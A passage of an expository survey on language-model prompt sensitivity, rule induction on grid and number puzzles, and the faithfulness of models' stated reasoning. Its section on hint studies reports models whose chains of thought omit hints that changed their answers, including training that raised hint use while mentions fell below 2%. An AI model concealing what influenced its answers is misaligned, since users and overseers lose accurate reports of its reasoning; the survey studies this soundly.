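Suppose a prompt has three positive reviews followed by a negative one. Majority-label bias favours "positive", but recency bias favours "negative". Moving the negative review to the front makes both biases favour "positive", so a model with both will give that answer more often, even though the four demonstrations are the same.

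In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that small changes of the kind Zhao and colleagues tested shifted performance by up to 30%. They also report that calibration, a correction to the model's output probabilities, reduced the effect.

Four demonstrations can be arranged in 24 ways and eight in 40,320. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fantastically ordered prompts and where to find them* that changing only the order could change accuracy substantially. The best order for one model was often not the best for another. Bertsch and colleagues (2024) later found that order matters much less when the prompt contains hundreds of demonstrations.

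Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) examined spacing, separators and capital letters in *Quantifying language models' sensitivity to spurious features in prompt design*. Their procedure, FormatSpread, tests a sample of plausible formats for a task and reports the range of results. The widest range was 76 percentage points, on tasks from the SuperNatural-Instructions collection. Later papers often quote this figure, but it is a maximum and doesn't show how much format matters in a typical case.

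### One character between the examples

Su and colleagues varied only the character that separates demonstrations. They tried 30 characters, including the new line, comma, question mark and hash sign, on three multiple-choice tests. The table gives the spread in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | ARC-Challenge (science) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
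| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

(The individual results put Qwen's spread on MMLU slightly higher, at 25.0, because they include a lower score with the dollar sign.)

Su and colleagues conclude that larger models are just as brittle, but the larger Llama model had the wider spread on only one of the three tests, and one pair of models is not enough to establish a trend in either direction.

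One character often accounts for most of the spread. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored 65.0% with the question mark and between 79.0% and 81.4% with each of the other 29 characters. GPT-4o, tested only on MMLU, ranged from 33.0% with the question mark to 78.6% with "@", a spread of 45.6 points, but scored at least 61% with 28 of the 30 characters.

Separators other than the newline may also have made it harder for a model to tell where one example ended and the next began, because they replaced the line break that put each demonstration on its own line. When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt naming the separator, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's average on CommonsenseQA rose from 52.2% to 77.8%. The 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 29.9% to 57.8%, but it also became more sensitive to the choice of character, with its spread widening from 29.1 to 46.4 points.

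The separator can also affect how well a model learns from the examples in its prompt. In one test, the model had to sort banking queries into categories with meaningless names such as "class_00", so it could learn what each name stood for only from the examples. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B varied between about 20% and 80% depending on whether a space or a new line separated the examples.

Su and colleagues also claim that changing the separator can put any model at the top of a ranking, but their full MMLU results support a weaker claim. When the three smaller models all use the same separator, Qwen or Gemma always comes first. Llama-3.1-8B can come first only if the models use different separators, which few people would accept as a fair comparison.

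### Order compared with choice of examples

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that choosing better demonstrations is more important than arranging them well. They used models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model. For each task, they drew ten sets of demonstrations and tested each set in ten orders, which gave 100 accuracies.

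The standard deviation along a row of the grid measures the effect of reordering one set of examples, and the standard deviation down a column measures the effect of changing the set while applying the same rearrangement. Averaged over models and tasks, the standard deviation was 1.97 percentage points for order and 2.25 for choice of examples. Each test had 500 questions, so 1.97 points corresponds to about ten questions.

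Li and colleagues conclude that the order of examples can matter as much as the choice of examples. However, the two measured effects are less separate than they look, because changing the examples also removes any advantage the old ones had in that particular order. If accuracy depends mostly on the combination of set and order, it will vary by similar amounts across sets and across orders, even when no set is much better than another overall. The study does show that someone who compares two sets, each in a single order, can easily mistake the effect of order for a difference in quality.

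The choice of examples mattered more in tasks with free-form answers, mainly mathematics, where it produced a standard deviation 46% larger than the order of examples did. In classification the standard deviation was only 9% larger. Larger models tended to vary less. The standard deviation for order fell from 2.23 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 1.19 in the largest, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model varied more than the 1-billion-parameter one. GPT-5-nano, at 2.34 points, was among the more sensitive models.

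Li and colleagues could find a good order for the demonstrations by testing up to 128 orders on separate questions from the same dataset. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than an average order on another, which suggests that there is no general rule for arranging demonstrations.

### Long prompts and medical questions

Format can also matter in prompts without demonstrations. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compared four ways of writing the same content: plain lines, continuous prose, a table, and Markdown (a simple notation for headings and lists). The five models tested included Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

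In the first experiment, the prompt gave between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, such as words to avoid and an exact closing sentence. With 80 rules, almost no essay satisfied all of them, whatever the prompt's format. The share of rules that models followed usually differed by only a few percentage points between Markdown and plain text. With 40 rules, Gemini's share was 18.1 points lower when the rules were in prose than when they were in plain lines, while the other four models' shares differed by less than 1 point.

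In the second experiment, models looked up facts in a long invented reference work. All four formats gave 98 to 100% accuracy up to about 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku scored 38.3% with plain lines and 81.7% to 86.7% with the other formats. The plain version was the shortest, so extra length can't explain its low score. But plain lines worked best for Claude Sonnet 5 at 512,000 tokens. Each figure comes from only 20 questions asked three times, and the results don't support a general rule about which format is best.

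Alkaeed (2026) warns in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* that minor rewording can alter clinical advice. The experiment used 100 questions from a medical exam dataset and older models, including GPT-3.5. With the original wording, 98 to 99% of responses were valid, compared with about 96% when terms were substituted and 93 to 95% when sentence structure was altered. The paper's conclusion refers to these figures as accuracy, but its definition of a valid response doesn't require the answer to be correct.

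Some of the substitutions also changed the meaning. One replaced "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it. A model that responds differently to those two words may be interpreting them correctly, so the study is weak evidence about sensitivity to form. Still, one of its examples shows why the issue matters in medicine, because restructuring a question changed the diagnosis from chronic lung disease to fluid on the lungs.

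### A mathematical account

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) try to explain why two prompts with the same meaning can lead to different answers. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Liu and Chu treat the log probability of the correct next token as a function of this list, log *π*(**h**).

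Let **h**₀ and **h**₁ be the hidden states for two versions of a prompt, and let Δ**h** = **h**₁ − **h**₀. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curved function by a straight line near a point, gives

log *π*(**h**₁) − log *π*(**h**₀) ≈ ∇log *π*(**h**₀) · Δ**h**.

The gradient ∇log *π*(**h**₀) measures how quickly the output changes as each number in the list changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so approximately

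|log *π*(**h**₁) − log *π*(**h**₀)| ≤ ‖∇log *π*(**h**₀)‖ × ‖Δ**h**‖.

For example, if the gradient has length 0.02 and the hidden states are 70 apart, the bound is 1.4. A change of 1.4 in the logarithm multiplies or divides the probability by about 4, so a probability of 20% could end up anywhere between about 5% and 81%. The probability could also stay at 20%, because Δ**h** may point in a direction that doesn't affect the output, so a high bound doesn't prove that a large change occurs.

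Liu and Chu found that the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 to about 70 across the layers of Llama3.2-3B. They contrast this with an image classifier that brought pictures of the same kind closer together through most of its layers, and argue that language models are sensitive because they lack this clustering. But the two sets of distances aren't directly comparable, because they scaled the image vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They can't have done the same for the language model, since its distances reached about 70. Those distances may have grown partly because the vectors got longer.

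They also measured which changes to a prompt move the hidden state furthest, using seven kinds:

- replacing one word in the first half of the template with a synonym
- replacing one word in the second half
- shifting a few tokens out of position
- reordering many tokens
- adding typing errors
- altering spacing, capitals or punctuation
- paraphrasing individual words

Changes that shifted the position of tokens had more effect than replacing words with synonyms. On a set of open-ended instructions, typing errors had the most effect, followed by changes to spacing and punctuation, and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to typing errors changing how words are split into tokens.

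Within each model family, a higher average bound correlated with a higher score on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Forcing the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer also reduced sensitivity. This reduction is almost inevitable, because the later layers then receive more similar inputs, and it does not explain why the model separates equivalent prompts. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and the straight-line approximation is reliable only over short distances.

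### The dispute over scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. On multiple-choice tests, researchers often compare the probabilities a model gives to the options without looking at what it would write. On open-ended tests, they often use a program that searches the response for an answer in a fixed form. Either method can mark a model wrong when it can answer correctly but would phrase the answer differently, and a new prompt format can easily change its phrasing.

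Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the responses with the usual methods where these were available. They also gave a second language model the question, the correct answer and the response, and used it to judge whether the response matched the correct answer.

With the usual scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The model rankings also became more stable. The table gives the average correlation between rankings from different templates, where 1 means the order of the models never changed.

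| Test | Models | Usual scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The results on MATH also support the argument, because the usual scoring program for that test recognises equivalent mathematical expressions and was as stable as the judge. But on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the correlation was only 0.50 even with the judge, so the choice of template still affected which model looked best.

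People then checked a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, each answered with all 12 templates. Hua and colleagues present the results as further evidence of stability. Across the six benchmarks, 73% of questions had the same result with every template, while at least one template changed the result on the other 27%. On GPQA Diamond, only 52% of questions had a consistent result. On ARC-Challenge, the figure for Gemma was 86%, but its overall accuracy hardly changed because gains on some questions offset losses on others, as in the example of the ten reviews.

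The objection applies to the studies in this section to different degrees, and it is a serious problem for the delimiter results. Su and colleagues appear to have scored the open models by comparing probabilities, but they scored GPT-4o with a program that searched for a letter from A to D. They replaced their first search program because it misread answers. The second program may also have missed correct answers, so GPT-4o's 33.0% with the question mark could be too low. Scoring the saved responses with a judge would settle this. However, changing the separator left the option letters unchanged, so there was less opportunity for a mismatch than when Hua and colleagues' templates changed the letters to numbers.

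The order effects are harder to dismiss, partly because they are modest. On ARC-Challenge, the judge's results for the seven models had standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points across templates, and Li and colleagues' average of 1.97 for order is at the top of that range. Li and colleagues scored free-form answers by exact match or numerical closeness, which could have added some errors, but Hua and colleagues did not vary the order of demonstrations, so their study provides no direct evidence about order effects.

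Eliav's essay rules were partly about form, so a program could check them without interpreting the answer. In the reference-work experiment, many of Claude Sonnet 5's errors at 512,000 tokens were responses saying it had insufficient information. A judge would also mark these wrong, because the model did not give the answer. By contrast, some of the medical results depend on how similar a response is to a reference answer, a measure that falls when a model gives the same diagnosis in different words.

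Liu and Chu explain changes in the probability of one token. Hua and colleagues mainly object that such probabilities exaggerate changes in a model's actual answers. Both could be right, since a model's probabilities can change a lot without changing its final choice.

The scoring method evidently accounts for much of the sensitivity to templates on multiple-choice tests, including some of the largest figures. It doesn't explain all of it, because human markers also found answers that changed from right to wrong. Nobody appears to have rescored the 76-point result from FormatSpread, so we don't know how much of it is due to scoring.

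### Sensitivity and the rule a model follows

A changed answer shows that the form of the prompt mattered, but not which rule the model followed before or after the change. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, draws a similar distinction from psychology. A test is *reliable* if equivalent versions of it give consistent scores, and *valid* if there is good evidence for what the scores are taken to mean, so a test can be reliable without being valid.

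Lin describes work by Oh and Demberg (2025) on moral dilemmas, in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. The reversal undermines the claim that those answers expressed stable moral views. It doesn't show whether they came from a preference for a certain label, for the first option, or for something else.

The film and restaurant prompt shows how far sensitivity and spurious generalisation can differ. In the table, three imaginary models receive that prompt with two separators, a new line and a semicolon. "Ordinary" reviews are like the demonstrations, and the disambiguating test has equal numbers of positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews. All figures are accuracy by sentiment, with the new line result first.

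| Model's behaviour | Ordinary reviews | Disambiguating test |
|---|---|---|
| A: follows topic with both separators | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| B: follows sentiment with the new line, topic with the semicolon | 100%, 100% | 100%, 0% |
| C: follows sentiment with the new line, always answers 1 with the semicolon | 100%, 50% | 100%, 50% |

A sensitivity study that used only ordinary reviews would reveal a problem in model C but none in A or B, even though C is the only one of the three that never classifies by topic. To detect the change in model B, a tester has to run the disambiguating test separately with each separator.

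## What models say about the rule they followed

A disambiguating test can detect only the rival rules that the tester has thought of. Asking the model which rule it used seems simpler, and the reply may describe a pattern that nobody suspected. But the explanation may not match what determined the answer, because the model generates it token by token, like any other text. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it names the factors that influenced the answer. If a model used a shortcut, a faithful explanation would describe that shortcut, but the model may describe the intended rule instead.

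### Grid puzzles that ask for a rule

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, collected stated rules for ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that Moskvichev and colleagues published in 2023. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same transformation turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the transformation and apply it to a test grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 test cases.

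The researchers tested three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each grid either as an image or as rows of digits, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and had to give a rule and an output grid. The human answers came from the 2023 study, whose participants saw images.

Members of the team then sorted the rules by hand. A *correct-intended* rule uses the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind, a *correct-unintended* rule fits the demonstrations in some other way, and an *incorrect* rule doesn't fit them. Four people independently sorted a sample of 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed on an average of 84.8% of the rules.

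In one puzzle, the solver must delete the highest and lowest shapes. A human participant wrote "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only", and Claude gave much the same rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes from smallest to largest, break ties by putting the lowest colour code first, and remove the first two. Gemini's rule fits every demonstration, although the colour codes are arbitrary labels. The table uses an invented puzzle with three shapes of equal size to show how such a rule can fit.

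| | Demonstration | Test grid |
|---|---|---|
| Top shape | Blue (code 1) | Green (code 3) |
| Middle shape | Yellow (code 4) | Blue (code 1) |
| Bottom shape | Red (code 2) | Cyan (code 8) |
| Removed by position | Blue and red | Green and cyan |
| Removed by Gemini's rule | Blue and red | Blue and green |

Swapping the codes for blue and yellow would leave the picture unchanged, but Gemini's rule would then remove the yellow and red shapes from the demonstration and no longer fit it. Gemini's rule led to a wrong output in both this puzzle and the real one.

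An unintended rule can also produce the right output. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colours, sort them by code and return the second lowest, which happened to be the right colour.

### Accuracy and stated rules

The next table shows the percentage of output grids that were correct. The models ran at medium reasoning effort, and in the last column they could also write and run Python code.

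| Solver | Text | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Humans | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

On text, o3 scored slightly higher than the human participants. Claude scored 60.2%, partly because of formatting. Accepting grids in other layouts raises its score to 72.5%.

People and o3 differ more in the rules they stated. The following percentages cover only cases with a correct output grid. The models worked from text and could use Python.

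| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Humans | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

o3's accuracy was 75.6% with Python and 77.1% without it. In the run without Python, its split was 68.4% intended, 22.4% unintended and 9.2% incorrect.

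Beger and colleagues report that 27% of o3's rules were unintended or incorrect, compared with 7% of humans' rules. The human figure is slightly too low because the total includes rules that couldn't be classified. Excluding those raises it to about 9%, still a third of o3's. Nobody recorded the rules of participants who got the grid wrong, so the comparison can't include those cases.

With images, accuracy understated how often the models identified the intended rule. Given Python, o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0% of cases but produced the correct grid in only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or the position of a shape, so a model could identify the transformation and still produce the wrong grid.

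### Is an unintended rule an error?

Beger and colleagues say that unintended rules fail to match the designer's intention but are not incorrect. As with the film and restaurant prompt, a solver who picks an unintended rule has made no logical mistake.

The choice still has consequences, which can be estimated from the published percentages. The table shows how often the output grid was right for each class of stated rule, again with text and Python.

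| Model | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96% | 55% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 54% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 36% | 24% |

An unintended rule led o3 and Gemini to the designer's answer only slightly more than half the time. In the other cases, it produced a different answer, so the test grid distinguished it from the intended rule. A benchmark whose test grids separated the rules less often would have marked more answers correct and hidden more of the shortcuts.

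A fair comparison with people would also require showing them the numeric codes. The participants saw coloured squares, so they could not have sorted shapes by code. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given the text version might use some of the same shortcuts, and that no one has tested this. Their argument is about whether high scores on the text version show that the models were using humanlike abstractions, as others had inferred.

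Some of the unintended rules did not involve codes. In one puzzle, the task is to identify the shape at the bottom of an overlapping stack, and Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. Covered shapes tend to have missing cells, so this rule works for the puzzle's demonstrations and all its test grids. It would fail if the bottom shape were solid and a higher one had holes.

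In a preliminary test on a newer model, GPT-5.2, the team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". On ARC-AGI-1, the older puzzle collection that ConceptARC imitates, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They interpret this as overfitting to the usual numerical code. The symbols may also be harder for the model to process, as the random strings in Tang, Zheng and colleagues' family puzzles seem to have been. The test doesn't depend on the model's self-reports.

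### Does the stated rule match the answer?

Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it, even if the grid was wrong. With text and Python, the rule matched the grid in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude. They treat this as evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning.

The check rules out explanations that are unrelated to the answer. It can't show how the model arrived at the rule, or whether the model would apply the same rule to another grid. A model that found the output in some other way could still describe it accurately.

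The rules also varied from run to run. The researchers ran 48 test cases three times. Each model's rule stayed in the same class across all three runs in only 54 to 56% of the eligible cases, although overall accuracy and the share of each class hardly changed. Gemini's sorting rule therefore describes one attempt at one puzzle and may not be how Gemini usually solves it.

### Ten tests for each rule

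It is hard to tell from one test grid whether a rule is general or just happens to work on that grid. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Their dataset, ConceptARC-100, has 100 puzzles per concept, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. They reviewed all 1,600 puzzles by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous demonstrations.

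The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.48% of the test grids on average. It solved at least one test grid in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%, and no other model solved all ten more often.

If the model had solved either all ten grids or none for each puzzle, it would have fully solved about 63% of the puzzles. If its chance of success had been the same on every grid and independent of the others, it would have fully solved about 1% (0.6348¹⁰). The actual figure, 23.17%, lies between these, so success depended on the puzzle, but the model often solved some grids and failed on others that followed the same rule. It may have applied a rule that worked only for some inputs, or applied the right rule but made mistakes when drawing the grid. Unlike Beger and colleagues, this team did not analyse the model's stated rules, which could have helped to separate the two explanations.

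An experiment with a much smaller network supports the idea of partial rules. The researchers trained the network's weights on the demonstrations instead of putting them in a prompt. It fully solved 2% of the puzzles when trained on three demonstrations per puzzle, and 58.3% when trained on 24.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' activations after the models had processed the demonstrations. They measured how often the activations for two puzzles with a shared property were closer together than those for two puzzles without it, where 50% would be chance. In a middle layer of Qwen3.5-27B, the figure was 73.4% for puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or removing shapes, and 64.5% for puzzles with the same concept. The researchers describe the link between this grouping and the model's answers as correlational.

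The grouping is also weak evidence about shortcuts like Gemini's. Both rules for the deletion puzzle involve the same operation, removing two shapes, and differ only in how the solver selects them. The model's internal numbers reflected selection method less than any other property, at 57.7%.

The percentages in both studies may not apply to the best models now available. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since the three that Beger and colleagues tested. Mondorf and colleagues left out the leading commercial systems, deliberately using models whose weights anyone can download so that others could reproduce the results.

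### Stating a rule without applying it

The closest evidence to the current frontier comes from Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Besides the usual test grid, each puzzle came with five other tasks:

- write a Python program that carries out the transformation
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule
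- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The three commercial models solved 84 to 89% of the ordinary test grids, but they passed all five extra tasks on 21 to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the team wrote by hand, they did so 1 to 8% of the time. The models often contradicted their own rules, even when they had written them correctly as programs. The researchers could check a program more strictly than a sentence by running it on hundreds of grids.

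Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passes each task 90% of the time, independently, will pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The researchers also set most of the models to low reasoning effort and presented each task in a fresh conversation, so the contradictions are between separate attempts, and a model may have inferred a different rule each time. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were the same in both runs. These results show that a model can state a rule correctly and still fail to use it later, but they don't show that the model misreported what it was doing when it stated the rule.

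### Answering without a correct rule

Models can also fail to state a rule that their answers seem to follow. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, gave models lists of numbers with their transformed versions. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], so that [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. After several examples, the model had to do one of two tasks:

- **Rule induction:** state the transformation.
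- **Example inference:** give the output for a new list.

The table shows accuracy with five examples for lists of three and five numbers.

| Model | State the rule, 3 numbers | Answer, 3 numbers | State the rule, 5 numbers | Answer, 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 68% | 35% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 47% | 68% | 58% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 | 44% | 79% | 22% | 65% |

Models usually gave more correct answers than correct rules. They also tended to need fewer examples to answer correctly than to state the rule. Stating a rule may be harder, since a general description can be wrong in more ways than one list of numbers. To check this, Li and colleagues altered one of three examples so that it broke the rule. Relative to its starting level, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 74% on stating the rule and 77% on answering. The similar falls mainly show that both tasks depend on the examples, though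 Li and colleagues took them to mean that the tasks were about equally hard.

A stronger result is that GPT-4o's accuracy on new number-list examples dropped from 76% to 56% when it was told to write down a rule and then apply it. If its direct answers had come from the rules it could state, the instruction should have made little difference.

The researchers propose that models rely on the examples most similar to the new input. They measured the distance between two lists as the largest difference between numbers in the same position:

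*d*(*x*, *x*′) = maxₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ|.

For [3, 3, 7] and [3, 4, 7], the differences are 0, 1 and 0, so the distance is 1. The outputs, [10, 10, 7] and [11, 11, 7], are also close, and a model could turn one into the other with a small adjustment.

Li and colleagues then controlled how close the five examples were to the new list. For GPT-4o and lists of five numbers, accuracy was 84% when every example was within a distance of 1, 66% with randomly chosen examples, and 49% when every number in every example differed from its counterpart in the new list by more than 1. They found the same pattern in problems presented as stories, code or strings of letters. This resembles the exemplar-based generalisation in Chan and colleagues' small transformers.

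The models probably combined information from several examples without forming a rule that they could state in general terms. The evidence doesn't support the strongest version of the claim, that a model copies from the single nearest example. GPT-4o still got 49% right without close examples. If only the nearest of three examples mattered, altering one at random should have affected about a third of the answers, but accuracy fell by about three quarters. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers could not include o1, the reasoning model then available.

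### Influences that explanations leave out

The models in the grid puzzles often described their shortcuts openly. Turpin and colleagues found the opposite in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they reordered the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct answer to every demonstration was A. The demonstrations then fit both "choose the correct option" and "choose A", and a new question whose correct answer was B, C or D could distinguish the two rules. The pattern influenced the models' answers, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and did not mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes this as a structural gap between reported and actual reasoning.

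The form of the question may explain some of the difference. Beger and colleagues asked for the rule behind a set of demonstrations, which invites a model to mention any regularity it has found. A model writing a chain of thought about a single question has little reason to discuss how the demonstrations were arranged. Researchers could follow up by asking the models in the "always A" experiment what the correct answers had in common.

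Later studies put the misleading cue in the question itself. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added six kinds of hint to exam questions. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives examples of such cues, including a sentence that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and a piece of grading code that accepts only C. The usual procedure is as follows:

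1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. Calculate the share of these in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer chain of thought is not more likely to disclose the hint. When Chen and colleagues trained models in a setting that rewarded using hints, the models used them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

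Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its changed answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. Models acknowledged hints least often when the hint appealed to consistency (35.5%) or attributed an answer to another person (53.9%). Training type and model family predicted the acknowledgement rate better than model size did.

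A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress mention of it in their output. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually doesn't learn of the influence.

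### What counts as admitting a hint

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues' test, although both used the same six categories of hint. The scoring method could account for part of the difference. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints attributed to another person, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

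How faithful a model appears also depends on what counts as acknowledging a cue. For the professor cue, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* instructs the judge to look for any reference to a professor, academic authority or Stanford. A model could write that it will ignore the professor, then rationalise the professor's answer, and still meet this criterion. Mentioning a cue is easier than admitting that it influenced the answer, so a lenient criterion makes models look more faithful.

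These tests can also wrongly count a model's silence about a hint as unfaithful. Studies of prompt sensitivity show that any extra sentence can change some answers. If an answer changed for that reason, the hint's content had no influence for the model to report. Testers can estimate how often this happens by adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length in place of the hint.

Models may also be selective about which influences they mention. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that usually acknowledges one type of cue may therefore rarely acknowledge another.

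### How a written step can lose its effect

Experiments on finished models don't reveal how unfaithful reasoning arises. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers on arithmetic problems with one written step between question and answer. All results wrap around at 97, so 97 counts as 0 and −1 as 96. For example:

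2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

To find out whether a model uses the written step, the researchers change it and check whether the answer changes. If they replace 18 with 40, a model that uses the step calculates 40 − 19 and answers 21, while a model that ignores it works from the original question and still answers 96. Without the change, both models' solutions look correct, so checking the written steps for errors can't distinguish them.

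Wang and colleagues put random errors into the training data, in the question, the written step or both. The final answer always came from the original numbers. Models learned to rely on the written step only when errors in it were rare. Once those errors passed a threshold, which depended on how many errors the questions contained, models increasingly ignored the step.

In one run, about 1% of the questions and 10% of the written steps contained an error. The model first learned to calculate from the written step. For a period after that, its predictions were close to random guesses whenever the question and the step disagreed. Eventually it worked from the question and ignored the step, which made sense because the question was more reliable.

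The researchers attribute the early preference for the written step to its simplicity, since using it leaves one operation to do instead of the two needed to work from the question alone. When they made the questions harder, it took more errors in the written step before models stopped using it. They conclude that clean training data and steps that each simplify the problem encourage faithful reasoning, while prolonged training can undermine it.

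A further experiment tested whether models skipped the written step more often when a shortcut was available, but its results are hard to interpret. The problems had the form (*a* − *b*) × *c*, and the shortcut was a value of *c*, such as 0, that gave the answer away. The researchers changed the written step and measured how often the answer stayed the same. When *c* is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the step contains, so even a model that used the step faithfully would appear to ignore it. The paper's account of the results also conflicts with its own definition of the measure.

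These networks had three layers and learned a single kind of problem by predicting the next token. Developers usually also train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues leave for future work. Their experiment shows one way a model can learn to write correct steps that have no effect on its answer, but it does not show that large models learned to do so for the same reason.

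### Using a stated rule as a hypothesis

There is better evidence for believing a model when it says it used a shortcut than when it says it followed the intended rule. When o3 and Gemini described an unintended rule, their output grids were wrong far more often than when they described the intended one, which is consistent with the descriptions being broadly accurate. A plausible explanation deserves less confidence, because models that followed "always A" or a professor's hint could also give one. The absence of a feature from an explanation is not good evidence that the feature had no influence.

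A stated rule predicts what the model will do on other inputs, which a tester can check. To test Gemini's sorting rule, one could give the colours new codes and leave the picture unchanged. If Gemini then removed a different set of shapes, matching the ones its rule selects, that would strongly support its explanation. If it removed the same shapes as before, the explanation was wrong or described only that one attempt. The test would need several runs, because the stated rules often changed between runs.

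To check a model's claim that it classified reviews by sentiment, a tester can keep the sentiment and change the topic, then keep the topic and change the sentiment. This is an ordinary disambiguating test, and if the model hasn't mentioned topic, someone still has to suspect that topic influenced its answers. Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a cue, so it targets the cue's influence without relying on the model to report it.

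## Measurements inside the model

A model's explanation may leave out what determined its answer, but researchers with the model's weights can examine the calculation itself. Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a block that updates each token's hidden state separately.

### Reading, switching off and copying

Suppose a model has labelled "The best noodles in town" by topic instead of sentiment. A researcher can investigate with three tools:

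- **Probing.** Record the hidden states for many reviews and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property such as topic from them.
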